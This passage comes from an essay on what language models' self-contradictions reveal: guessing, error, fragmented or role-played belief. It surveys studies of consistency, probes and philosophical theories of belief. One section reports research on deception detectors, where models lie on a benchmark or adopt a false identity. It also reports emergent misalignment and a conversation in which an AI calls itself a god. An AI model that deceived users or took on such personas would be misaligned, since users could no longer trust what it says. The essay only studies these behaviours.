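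All of this depends on a lenient test, which credits a model with knowing an answer if it gets it right six times, five of them at a temperature of 0.5. If the bridge opened in 1932, the model in the bridge example would pass 43% of the time, even though it gives the wrong year in three out of ten answers at a temperature of 1. But few of the questions drew such mixed answers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, each model got about two-thirds of the questions right all six times, about 30% wrong all six times, and less than 4% right only some of the time. The models had between 7 and 27 billion parameters, and larger current models may slip less often.

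These findings support a diagnosis of error only in the loose sense that the models made mistakes. If a model correctly places the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean six times out of six but puts it in the Pacific under another prompt, this shows that its answer depends on the prompt, not that it believes the trench is in the Pacific. Simhi and colleagues describe such a wrong answer as one that doesn't match the model's internal knowledge, which makes it closer to a slip of the tongue than to a false belief.

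The reversal curse is another way a model can have information but fail to use it. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named it in a paper showing that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". For example, a model trained on the invented sentence "The designer of the bridge was Ada Holm" may answer "Ada Holm" when asked who designed the bridge, but have no answer when asked what Ada Holm designed. *Is This Your Final Answer?* mentions the curse as an example of models failing to connect facts that imply each other.

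Such a model contradicts itself only if it goes on to deny that she designed the bridge. Either way, whether it seems to know who designed the bridge depends on which of the two the tester asks about. An idealised knowledge base would give the same answer however the question was worded. But a language model may have information in its weights that it can't use to answer a particular question, and a contradiction may be evidence of this.

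### Consistently wrong and unreliably right

Instability is an imperfect test for ignorance because models sometimes give stable answers when they don't know and unstable ones when they do. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method can't help when a model is consistently wrong because its training data contained a common misconception. Simhi and colleagues found in *HACK* that many correct answers came with low certainty, even on questions that the model had got right six times.

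*Is This Your Final Answer?* measures how far one can trust stability anyway. Its method resembles cross-examination. The researchers put a sentence on the same topic, but irrelevant to the answer, in front of a question, and check whether the answers change. One example begins "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" and then asks which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They collect 30 answers to the plain question and 30 with added sentences, and define the cross-contextual consistency of question $x$ as

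$$\text{C3}(x) = 1 - D(P_{\text{plain}}, P_{\text{added}})$$

where $D$ is a distance between the two sets of answers, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

A model can score high on this measure and still contradict itself, because the score reflects how much the added sentences change the spread of its answers, not how varied they are. If the bridge model splits 70–30 between 1932 and 1934 both with and without the added sentences, the distance is zero and the score is a perfect 1, even though its answers conflict.

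Averaged over 16 models, the score separated right answers from wrong ones very well on simple arithmetic problems, with an AUROC of 0.917. On short factual questions from SimpleQA, it reached 0.823. Repeating the question and counting how often the answers agreed did nearly as well there, at 0.792, so the added sentences helped only a little. Asking the models how confident they were did no better than chance, at 0.490. On school-level statistics questions, even the new score reached only 0.597, not far above chance.

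The researchers plausibly suggest that the statistics result arises because certain statistical ideas trigger misconceptions that many models share. They sorted questions by average accuracy and consistency into four groups: mastered, brittle, biased and unlearned. Brittle questions get mostly right but unstable answers, while biased ones get stable wrong answers. The statistics questions included a large cluster of biased ones. The researchers divided the groups at the median, so a question counts as stable only compared with the others. Each group describes how 16 models do on average.

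If models can hold false beliefs, their stable wrong answers are the best candidates. A model that gives the same false date however the question is worded, and whose other statements fit that date, behaves as if it were mistaken. A search for contradictions won't find the false date, because the model never contradicts itself about it. The contradictions that testers do find come mostly from guesses and from models that have the right answer but produce it only under some prompts.

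### Telling the cases apart

Two checks can largely separate these cases. One is to repeat the question in the same words, in fresh conversations, and see whether the answer stays the same. The other is to see whether the right answer is recoverable, meaning that the model gives it reliably under some other prompt that doesn't contain it. *HACK* similarly sorts wrong answers by certainty and knowledge. It calls any wrong answer that a model gives with certainty but without knowledge an "uninformed guess", so the term covers both memorised falsehoods and confident inventions.

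The second check has two weaknesses. It requires the tester to know the right answer, so someone who is asking a model about the bridge because she doesn't know the date can't use it. It can also succeed by luck. A model that guesses evenly between two years has a 1 in 64 chance of being right six times in a row, and a tester who tries 20 different prompts has about a 27% chance of finding at least one under which this happens. The tester should therefore choose the prompts in advance, or confirm any success with new attempts. (Probes that look for what a model takes to be true while it is answering are a separate kind of check.)

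The table applies to questions on which a model has given at least one wrong answer.

| Answers to the repeated question | Right answer recoverable? | Likely diagnosis | Check that identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | No | Ignorance: the model is guessing. | The answers still vary after rewording, reasoning and asking from the other side, and no prompt reliably brings out the right one. |
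| Unstable | Yes | The model has the information but reaches it unreliably. | A prompt chosen in advance, such as a request to reason first, brings out the right answer every time. |
| Stable and wrong | No | Error, or a guess that training has made stable. | The wrong answer survives rewording and irrelevant added sentences. If the model's answers about what follows from it also fit, error is more likely than a guess. |
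| Stable and wrong | Yes | A slip tied to the prompt. | The wrong answer recurs under one prompt and the right one recurs under a neutral prompt. |

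## Does a model that contradicts itself believe anything?

Diagnosing error in a model assumes that the model has beliefs. Giving the same wrong date however the question is worded suggests a false belief but doesn't establish one, since a misprinted timetable also shows the same wrong time every day and has no beliefs. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several criteria for deciding whether a system has beliefs, and contradictions matter more under some of them than under others.

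### Irrational and arational

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't is irrational, because she falls short of a standard of rationality that applies to her. A toaster is arational, because no such standard applies to it. If a language model is like the person, a contradiction is a defect in its thinking. If it is like the toaster, the contradiction may still mislead users, but it breaks no rule of reason.

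Their case that some models are arational starts from what makes a state a belief. Beliefs represent the world, but so do imaginings. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake if she works in a bank, whereas someone who believes it does. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective even if it brings benefits such as confidence in the kitchen. The argument then runs as follows:

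1. A state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness.
2. The standard for a state inside a model depends on what the model is supposed to do.
3. A model trained only to predict text is supposed to match the probabilities of the next token in its training data.
4. Its internal states are therefore correct if they help with that, whether or not they are true.
5. So none of them is a belief.

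Hofweber and colleagues accept that such a model may build an internal picture of the world, and that the picture may be largely true. But truth would only be a means to prediction. If a simpler, false picture predicted the text better, a model that used it would be working as intended.

Training text contains contradictions, so a model that learns it well should reproduce them. If some sources date the bridge's opening to 1932 and others to 1934, a pure text predictor does its job by giving both years. People, by contrast, learn from a world in which the bridge opened only once, and Hofweber and colleagues take this to be why human beliefs ought to be consistent.

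### Training for truthfulness

After training a model to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the raters reward truthful answers, being true becomes part of the function of the model's internal states. Those states can then be beliefs, and a contradiction between them is a failing. Giving the model camera images of its surroundings, or training it on text the developer selected for its truth, might have the same effect.

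For models of this kind, they propose a measure of how strongly a model believes a claim $p$. It uses the model's probabilities for its possible replies to "Is it the case that $p$?":

$$\text{cr}(p) = \frac{\text{as}(p)}{\text{as}(p) + \text{ds}(p)}$$

Here as($p$) is the total probability of replies that assent, such as "yes" or "indeed", and ds($p$) is the total for replies that dissent. Suppose a model is asked whether the bridge opened in 1932, and it has a 63% chance of assenting, 27% of dissenting and 10% of evading the question. Its degree of belief is 0.63/(0.63 + 0.27) = 0.7. The measure captures only the belief a model reveals in its answers, so it doesn't work for a model that lies.

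The definition also allows the same model to have a degree of belief of 0.7 that the bridge did *not* open in 1932. But a model that aims at truth has a reason to avoid this. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances between degrees of belief and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If the model has a degree of belief of 0.7 in both claims, its score is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 whether or not the bridge opened in 1932. With 0.5 in both, its score would always be 0.50, so the model could become more accurate without learning anything about the bridge. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that any degrees of belief that violate the laws of probability can be improved in this way.

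Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a weak point in the argument about training. Raters reward answers they believe are true, and they are sometimes wrong. Marking answers against a reliable key would connect training more closely to truth, but only for questions that have such a key.

The idea that a state's purpose decides whether it is a belief has a harder problem. Hofweber and colleagues say that training on true text gives a model beliefs only if somebody chose the text because it was true. Two developers could train identical models on identical text, one choosing it because it was true and the other because it was cheap. On this view, only the first model could have beliefs, even though both would give the same answers and contradict themselves in the same places, so no test of the models could reveal the difference.

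*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) disputes a related argument that a language model can't know anything because it only predicts sequences. It replies that a system's goal doesn't determine how the system reaches it. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet people came to track the truth in many matters because doing so helped. This doesn't quite answer Hofweber and colleagues, who accept that a text predictor might track truth as a means to prediction. But the comparison with evolution does challenge step 2. If the process that shaped a system sets the standard of correctness for its states, human beliefs would be correct when they helped our ancestors to reproduce. Anyone who thinks that human beliefs are instead correct only if they are true needs to explain why the same could not hold for the states of a text predictor.

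Even if a model is subject to rational standards, its contradictions are hard to interpret. Pretraining rewards it for reproducing conflicting text, and later training rewards it for being truthful, so a contradiction may be a failure to meet those standards or an accurate copy of the data. Hofweber and colleagues suggest telling the two apart by training models on text whose consistency the experimenter controls. They report that in an experiment of this kind, the model's probabilities followed the degree of inconsistency in the data. They think this largely supports the view that rational standards have an effect, but we would expect the same result from a model that only copies its data.

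### Indifference to truth

*ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024), by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argues that ChatGPT's output is bullshit at least in a "soft" sense, which requires indifference to truth but no intention to deceive, because the program's purpose is to produce text that looks human. The term comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that bullshitters don't care what the truth is, whereas liars care because they want to hide it. On the paper's view, a false answer is no more of a malfunction than a true one, since the same process produces both. The two dates for the bridge would then be neither a guess nor a mistake, because getting the date right was never the model's purpose.

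The claim rests on what the program is for, so Herrmann and Levinstein's reply applies here too: a program built to produce plausible text may represent what is true in order to do so. Hofweber and colleagues' point about later training also applies, since developers now reward correct answers. But these replies show at most that a model's answers depend on the truth. That doesn't show that the model cares about the truth, since a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature without the thermometer caring about it.

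Frankfurt's term "bullshit" may also imply an ability that chatbots lack. Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, defines bullshitting as publicly committing oneself to a claim without having a view on whether it is true. He sees no reason to think that chatbots can either do this or lie.

When we diagnose a contradiction, whether the model's answers depend on the truth matters more than whether the model cares about it. If a model represents the bridge's date and uses that representation when it answers, we can ask whether the representation is wrong, even if the model doesn't care about the truth.

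### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein give four criteria, each a matter of degree, for judging whether a representation inside a model counts as a belief. They apply these criteria to what an observer can read from the model's activations, for example with a probe.

| Criterion | What it requires | Does a contradiction break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on matters where the model ought to have true beliefs. | Only slightly. One side is false, but a believer can be wrong about some things. |
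| Coherence | It respects logic or the laws of probability, stays the same under rewording, and covers combined sentences such as "$p$ and $q$". | Yes, if the representation itself changes between the two statements. |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works across different subjects. | Not by itself. |
| Use | The model relies on it in working out what to write. | Possibly, if the representation stays the same while the statements conflict. |

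So contradictory statements don't automatically violate the coherence criterion, because it applies to the representation behind them. The small Llama model judged Arabic claims barely better than chance, but a probe could still separate the true claims from the false ones. If the probe was reading the model's own representation of truth, the failure was more likely in how the model used that representation than in the representation itself.

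A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. The training sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". On one set of common facts, adding negations reduced the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently learned some property that coincides with truth only in sentences without a "not".

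Checking only for coherence doesn't solve this, because other properties are just as coherent as truth. For example, a probe that detected what most Westerners believe might also pass a coherence test.

Use is the hardest criterion to check, because nobody fully understands how a model turns its representations into text. One method is to alter a representation and see whether the model's answers change. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked models whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, then shifted the activations that seemed to mark truth towards those that marked falsehood. If this systematically makes the answers worse, the model was probably using those activations.

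Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria. Large models did well on accuracy, and shifting activations along the directions found with probes reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence of use. Training probes on varied data yielded a direction for truth that held across subjects. Coherence, the criterion contradictions bear on most directly, was only moderate, but that doesn't mean the models failed it. Herrmann and Levinstein don't require perfect coherence of models, since people don't have it either.

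### Whether a chatbot's knowledge guides what it does

Broersen argues that chatbots fail the requirement of use altogether, at least for the knowledge they put into words. He accepts that a chatbot knows things in the loose sense in which a book contains knowledge, but he denies that this knowledge guides its behaviour. In a classical knowledge-based system, different knowledge would probably have led to different behaviour. He claims that a chatbot has no mechanism to ensure this.

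His main example is chess. A chatbot can recite the rules perfectly, including some that amateurs forget, and then make an illegal move. Chatbots also apologise for a mistake and then repeat it. He puts this down to training that makes them apologise whenever a user complains. He also got a chatbot to agree that it should comply with special requests, but it still replied when he asked it to stop responding.

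These cases show that a chatbot's knowledge sometimes fails to guide it. Broersen argues that it never does, using a thought experiment in which developers train a model on chess books that state the rules wrongly but record only legal games. The model would recite the wrong rules and play by the right ones, and nothing in it would register the conflict. He concludes that ordinary models' words and behaviour agree only because they agree in the human writing in the training data, and that more training will hide the disconnect between knowledge and behaviour without removing it.

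The thought experiment shows that training *could* produce a model whose statements and behaviour are independent, but not that they are independent in models trained on ordinary text, where using a rule to choose a move might well improve prediction. The experiments that alter activations also suggest that some representations of truth influence what models write. They don't directly refute Broersen, because changing a model's verdict on whether Paris is in France is very different from getting it to follow a rule it has stated when it plays a game.

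Broersen concedes that when an operator's instructions state how a model should behave, the model's behaviour depends partly on that statement. The same can be true when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because a rule it has just written down is then part of its context. When a model recites the rules in one conversation and breaks them in another, the rules it recited are not in the second conversation's context.

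He also considers the objection that people fail to act on what they know. He answers that a person who notices such a conflict gives reasons, then changes her behaviour or her opinion, while a chatbot only produces the apology, so the response to a contradiction reveals more than the contradiction itself.

### In-between belief

The discussion so far has been about what lies inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat that as half of the problem and the model's dispositions to act as the other half. On a dispositional account, believing something means being ready to say, do and think the things that go with it.

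The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel explains belief in terms of dispositions. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes the three sorts he counts: dispositions to behave in certain ways, to have certain other mental states, and to have certain conscious experiences. On this account, a being with only some of the dispositions that go with believing a claim is a borderline case, and it is wrong to say flatly either that it believes the claim or that it doesn't.

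People are often in this position. Someone who learned the year the bridge opened at school thirty years ago may pick 1932 from a list but fail to recall it unprompted, and may say 1934 when hurried. Once we have described what she would say in each situation, there is no further fact about whether she *really* believes that it opened in 1932, just as there is no further fact about whether a man with thinning hair is really bald once we have described his hair.

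This differs from being unsure. A person who is 70% confident in 1932 will say "probably 1932" every time, and her dispositions are consistent. The bridge model gives 1932 seven times and 1934 three times, always without hedging. Its dispositions conflict, so it is a better candidate for in-between belief than for a 70% degree of belief.

A language model may also be in between in another way. If it has no conscious experiences, it lacks one part of the profile for every claim, including those on which it never wavers. Schwitzgebel has suggested a separate term, "belief*", for states that have the behavioural and cognitive parts without the experience. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes his behavioural condition, which is that the model, when asked directly about a claim, consistently outputs that claim or something similar in content. The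 bridge model doesn't meet this condition for either year.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee much. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) found that mild interference from the context could quickly change a model's answers, even on facts where those answers had agreed perfectly. Answers held up better when the model also answered a set of neighbouring questions coherently. This fits a dispositional account, on which one reliable answer is a small part of believing something.

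Predicting what a model will say next requires knowing which situations produce which answer, and calling its state "in between" doesn't provide that information. The term is mainly a reminder not to insist on a yes or no where the model's behaviour doesn't support either.

### Predicting decisions from one degree of belief

Another approach is to ask whether attributing beliefs to a model helps an observer predict what it will do. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that this needs some standard of rationality, because any behaviour will fit some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences. Smolin and Wilder's study of September 2026 now provides a detailed test of this kind.

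The researchers gave nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

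For every case they asked for 16 outputs. Three were reports of likelihood: a number, a choice between ranges, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 presented the same four choices in three ways: as a minimum probability for acting, as a bet, and as a statement of how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. For example, a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not is worth taking when the probability of disease is above one in three. Screening is worthwhile above the same probability if missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one.

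Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 outputs for a case. For each yes-or-no decision $j$, the chance of a "yes" depends on $z$ like this:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{yes}_j)}{1 - \Pr(\text{yes}_j)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

The numbers $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ set how much belief the model needs before it acts and how sharply it switches. With $\alpha_j = 0$ and $\beta_j = 3$, for example, the chance of a "yes" is 50% when $z$ is 0.5, 77% when it is 0.6 and over 99% when it is 0.9. Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a stronger belief never makes a "yes" less likely. Without this kind of restriction, a single number could encode any behaviour.

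They estimated these settings from some of the cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they inferred $z$ from the three reports alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred $z$ from the decisions alone and predicted the reports. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases ranked in the right order, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains, and the predictions explained 60–90% of the variation in the outputs. Less capable models scored much lower. Their decisions still tended to follow the inferred belief, but the relationship was weak and noisy. Using two hidden numbers instead of one, or a more flexible curve, barely changed the predictions.

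For the strongest models, settings estimated from two ways of presenting a choice also predicted decisions under the third, and settings from two domains carried over to the other. These predictions were markedly worse for weaker models. In the best models, the single probability a model stated when asked did over 90% as well as all its other answers combined.

The study also shows how one belief can produce answers that look contradictory. Suppose a model says that a patient has a 40% chance of kidney disease, then declines a bet that is worth taking if the chance is above 33%. The two answers conflict if the model is following the stated payoffs. But if it bets only when its confidence is above 50%, both answers are consistent with a belief of 40%. Weaker models often behaved somewhat like this and required more confidence when the choice was presented as a bet. The strongest model shown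 stayed close to the instructed thresholds however the choice was presented.

### What successful prediction leaves open

These results support treating belief as a useful predictor of what highly capable models do when they are uncertain about a yes-or-no question and are given the evidence. The bridge example falls outside that scope because the model has to recall a fact from its weights, and the alternatives are flat assertions rather than likelihoods.

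The study also misses an important test for contradictions, because it has no kidney question about how likely it is that the patient does *not* have the disease. A model could give 70% for the disease and 70% for its absence, and still score well as long as its answers to the study's questions rose and fell together. This is a practical concern because GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the nine models, often gives the same answer to a question and its negation.

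Prediction also doesn't settle what the inferred number is. A simple calculator that worked out a patient's risk from age and blood pressure, then compared it with a threshold supplied by the user, would pass the kidney test almost perfectly. Few people would say that it believed anything. The models can handle patients, werewolves and experiments without a separate program for each, but this is a difference in range. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs.

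Someone who needs to rely on a model can use the findings without settling that dispute. If the model's likelihoods and decisions on some kind of question fit a single degree of belief, that belief may be false, so error is a possible diagnosis. If they don't fit, as with the date of the bridge, the model may have no particular belief about the date to be wrong about, even if it has many beliefs about other things.

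## Do the conflicting statements come from one believer?

If one historian dates a bridge to 1932 and another dates it to 1934, at least one of them is wrong, but neither has contradicted herself. Conflicting statements show a failing in a believer only if that believer holds both. A language model may not be a single believer in this sense. It is a set of weights that many people use at once in unrelated conversations, and it may be playing different characters, drawing on separate bodies of belief, or repeating majority views that don't fit together.

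### Characters

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, starts from the fact that a language model learns from documents by many authors who disagree. Inferring what sort of author wrote a document helps the model predict how it continues. Andreas tested this with an invented encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, whose type is not stated. He trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles, then had it write its own.

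Of the new articles, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author and 36% only an O-type author. Halfway through an article, a probe of the network's internal state identified which type of author it was imitating with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time. The network contradicted itself from one article to the next, but about two-thirds of its articles were internally consistent. He concludes that the beliefs belong to the authors such a model imitates, and that we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to have a belief about any proposition. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues similarly described chatbots as playing roles from a wide repertoire.

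This could explain the bridge answers. Suppose that 70% of the training texts about the bridge follow the county register and 30% follow the newspaper. A fresh conversation gives no clue about which kind of author is speaking, so the model answers 1932 about 70% of the time. But once it has written 1934, that answer is part of the context, and the model should then give anniversaries that fit 1934. Ten fresh conversations can therefore produce different dates even though each is internally consistent.

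Imitation can also produce contradictions within one text, as the O-type articles show. But some contradictions are hard to attribute to any author. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a sentence in which the speaker had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and the model added that she always made it for them when they were a child. Andreas treats this as a failure to imitate a coherent author.

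### How deep a role goes

If a model is only playing a part, what it represents as true should stay the same. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as 15 historical figures. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model defended true claims from the figure's era 64.9% of the time, but falsehoods believed in that era only 14.2% of the time. Probes showed little change in how it represented truth. A different training method did change this, so that the era's falsehoods scored as more true on the probe and modern truths rejected in that era scored as less true. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model malicious in general, also changed how the model represented truth.

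Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a large change in a model's representations without any training. They replayed existing conversations to a Gemma model, including one in which an AI praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The model's representation of general facts stayed roughly the same, but on questions related to the conversation it inverted, so the probe classified true answers as false and false ones as true. Either the model's beliefs had changed or the probe was tracking what was true in the story, and the inversion alone doesn't show which.

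One way to check whether a model is playing a character is to tell it that it can stop. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, did this with Google's Gemini after giving it prompts from MASK, a benchmark for lying. Gemini almost always dropped the assigned character and identified itself. One of its earlier replies, written as a secret service agent, included stage directions, which suggests that it was writing a scene rather than lying to anyone.

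The result was different when a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept making the claim despite ordinary requests to stop. Smith and colleagues considered whether it was merely obeying the prompt, but telling it "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. They think the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, its statements inside and outside that conversation conflict because its belief changed, and neither was a lie.

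### Candidates for the holder of a belief

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare the main candidates for what might hold a model's beliefs. They report that the philosophers David Chalmers, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman all reject the weights, because a model behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs would predict what it does. The hardware is no better a candidate, since a chip may serve many conversations and a conversation may move between data centres.

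The remaining candidate for the believer is the conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity that has "quasi-beliefs" and is tied to a thread of conversational memory. Beckmann and Butlin prefer a slightly smaller unit, the part of a conversation run by one model. As a model processes each token, it stores vectors that it uses when processing later tokens. If a product switches models partway through a conversation, the new model can't use these vectors and has to process the whole text with its own weights. Beckmann and Butlin think the switch creates a new believer, while Chalmers counts it as the same thread.

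Jonathan Birch has objected that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too weak a connection for a lasting believer. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the vectors a model stores as it processes the text carry much more. In Llama 3 70B, the 101st token can draw on 64,000 separate signals from the first hundred. In a small experiment, they took a conversation in which a Qwen model had come to describe itself as conscious and edited the stored vectors without changing the text. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times with the original vectors and a language model all ten times with the edited ones. This shows that the stored vectors affect the model's answers, though the same model would normally rebuild almost identical vectors from the transcript.

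Beckmann and Butlin also propose that personas might hold beliefs, where a persona is a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that a model can return to, such as the helpful assistant. A persona could be a separate believer in each conversation, or a single believer wherever the same model adopts it. The choice affects whether two answers about the bridge come from the same believer.

| Holder of the belief | 1932 and 1934 in two fresh conversations | 1932 and 1934 in one conversation |
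|---|---|---|
| The weights | One holder | One holder, unless the product switched models |
| A conversation as run by one model | Two holders | One holder, unless the product switched models |
| A thread | Two holders | One holder, even after a switch |
| A persona within one conversation | Two holders | One holder, unless the persona or model changed |
| A persona across a model's conversations | One holder, if the persona is the same | One holder, unless the persona or model changed |

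The last option allows one holder to believe both sides of a contradiction. Suppose two users tell the same persona incompatible things about a recent event, and it believes both users. Beckmann and Butlin don't find this very troubling. They compare it to a person who believes different things at different times because she has had different experiences.

That comparison doesn't work for the bridge. The ten conversations began with the same words, so differences in experience can't explain the different answers. A person whose answer depended on a random draw would seem not to have made up her mind, and so would a persona.

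There may be no single right choice of believer. In *The Artificial Self*, Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues (2026) argue that the instance, the model and the persona are all coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity. For predicting answers, the useful believer is the one whose answers fit together, and which one that is may vary by subject. Smolin and Wilder fitted a single degree of belief to 16 outputs about the same case, which suggests that, on some questions, a capable model's separate answers do fit together.

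### Fragments

A single believer can also hold conflicting beliefs without putting them together. The philosopher David Lewis gave an example from his own life in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true, but he never believed all three at once. His beliefs were split into fragments that guided him in different situations. One included the street's direction, another included the railway's, and both included the belief that the two were parallel. When he noticed the conflict, he concluded that both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

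In terms of possible worlds, a fragmented believer has several epistemic states instead of one. If $e_1, e_2, \dots$ are the fragments, each leaving at least one world open, then the believer believes $p$ if at least one fragment settles it:

$$Bp \iff \text{for some } i,\ p \text{ is true in every } w \in e_i$$

Such a believer can believe $p$ in one fragment and $\neg p$ in another, but it can't believe "$p$ and $\neg p$", because no fragment supports a proposition that is false in every world. This avoids the unrealistic combined beliefs that Levesque's logic of explicit belief produces. A contradiction between fragments doesn't commit the believer to every proposition, because each fragment is consistent.

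Later philosophers have used fragments to explain failures of memory and reasoning. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo propose describing a mind by what information it can use for which purposes. Someone may be unable to name an English word ending in "mt" but agree at once that "dreamt" is one. The information is available for checking an answer but not for producing one. Language models show a similar pattern when they reject an answer they have just given, or can supply one name when given another but not the reverse.

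Fragmentation also fits the differences between languages. The small Llama model that did so badly in Arabic could have information that it uses when answering in English but not in Arabic. But Lewis corrected his beliefs once he put them together, and the correction lasted. A model shown its English and Arabic answers side by side may correct one of them in that conversation, but its weights don't change, so the same conflict can recur in the next conversation.

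The fragmentation account can also fit any contradiction if we can keep adding fragments. For it to explain anything, we have to identify which settings bring each fragment into use before seeing the answers. Language and wording are reasonable candidates. But when the bridge model gives two dates in response to the same words in fresh conversations, no change of setting could have brought a different fragment into use.

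### Majority views that do not fit together

Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, suggest that a model's confidence in a sentence roughly follows the share of authors in its training text who affirm it. If this happens for each sentence separately, the model may end up with inconsistent views even if every author is consistent.

Suppose that three authors write about the bridge and its tolls:

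| | This bridge opened before 1933 | Every bridge that opened before 1933 charges a toll | This bridge charges a toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second author | Yes | No | No |
| Third author | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose three authors write about a bridge. The first thinks that it opened before 1933, that all such bridges charge a toll, and that this one therefore does too. The second agrees about the date but thinks that this bridge is an exception to the rule and charges no toll. The third accepts the rule but thinks that the bridge is too recent for it to apply, and that it charges no toll. Each author is consistent, but the majority views contradict each other, because most of the authors think that the bridge opened before 1933, most think that all such bridges charge a toll, and most think that this one doesn't. Political theorists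 call this a discursive dilemma. Betz and Richardson think that it may partly explain why one language model judged that Warsaw is north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw.

The dilemma needs at least three statements. Any two majorities share at least one author, so if every author is consistent, one majority can't date the bridge to 1932 while another dates it to 1934. Majority views therefore can't explain why a model gives both dates, though disagreement among its sources could help explain it.

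Betz and Richardson tested the idea on small models trained from scratch in an artificial language used only to rank 200 items, as one might rank tennis players by height. They created 120 groups of 5, 15 or 25 imaginary authors, each with a consistent ranking of some of the items, and trained a model on each group's texts. Where most authors in a group had expressed a view on a statement, the model's confidence in it was close to the share who agreed. Some models violated as many as one in five of the constraints that Betz and Richardson checked, which rule out cycles like the one with the three cities.

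Models tended to have more violations when the majority views of the group they were trained on contained more, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson take this as strong evidence that aggregation causes the inconsistency. It is evidence that aggregation contributes, but at this correlation the majority views account for only about 29% of the variation between models.

Their measure also counts some reasonable states of mind as violations. Given three statements that can't all be true, it counts a violation if the two lowest degrees of belief add up to more than 1. In the toll example, two-thirds of the authors support each of the three majority views, so the sum is 4/3. But at most two of the three views can be true, so the laws of probability allow all three probabilities to add up to as much as 2, as they do here. A model that called each view two-thirds likely would be coherent,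 and would contradict itself only if it flatly asserted all three. But in a second study, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson found that the trained models also broke laws of probability.

### Training a model on its own conclusions

Betz and Richardson then tried to remove the inconsistencies by having each model train on its own writing:

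1. The model receives prompts made from sentences it strongly believes.
2. It continues them, often by drawing conclusions from what it has written so far.
3. The software keeps well-formed sentences from the texts to which the model gave the highest scores.
4. The model trains on those sentences, and the process repeats, 600 times in all.

A model with the majority views about the bridge might write that the bridge opened before 1933 and that all bridges that opened before 1933 charge a toll, and conclude that this one charges a toll. The model initially disbelieved that conclusion, but training on it would make the model more confident that it is true. Repeating this process enough times could make the model's views consistent.

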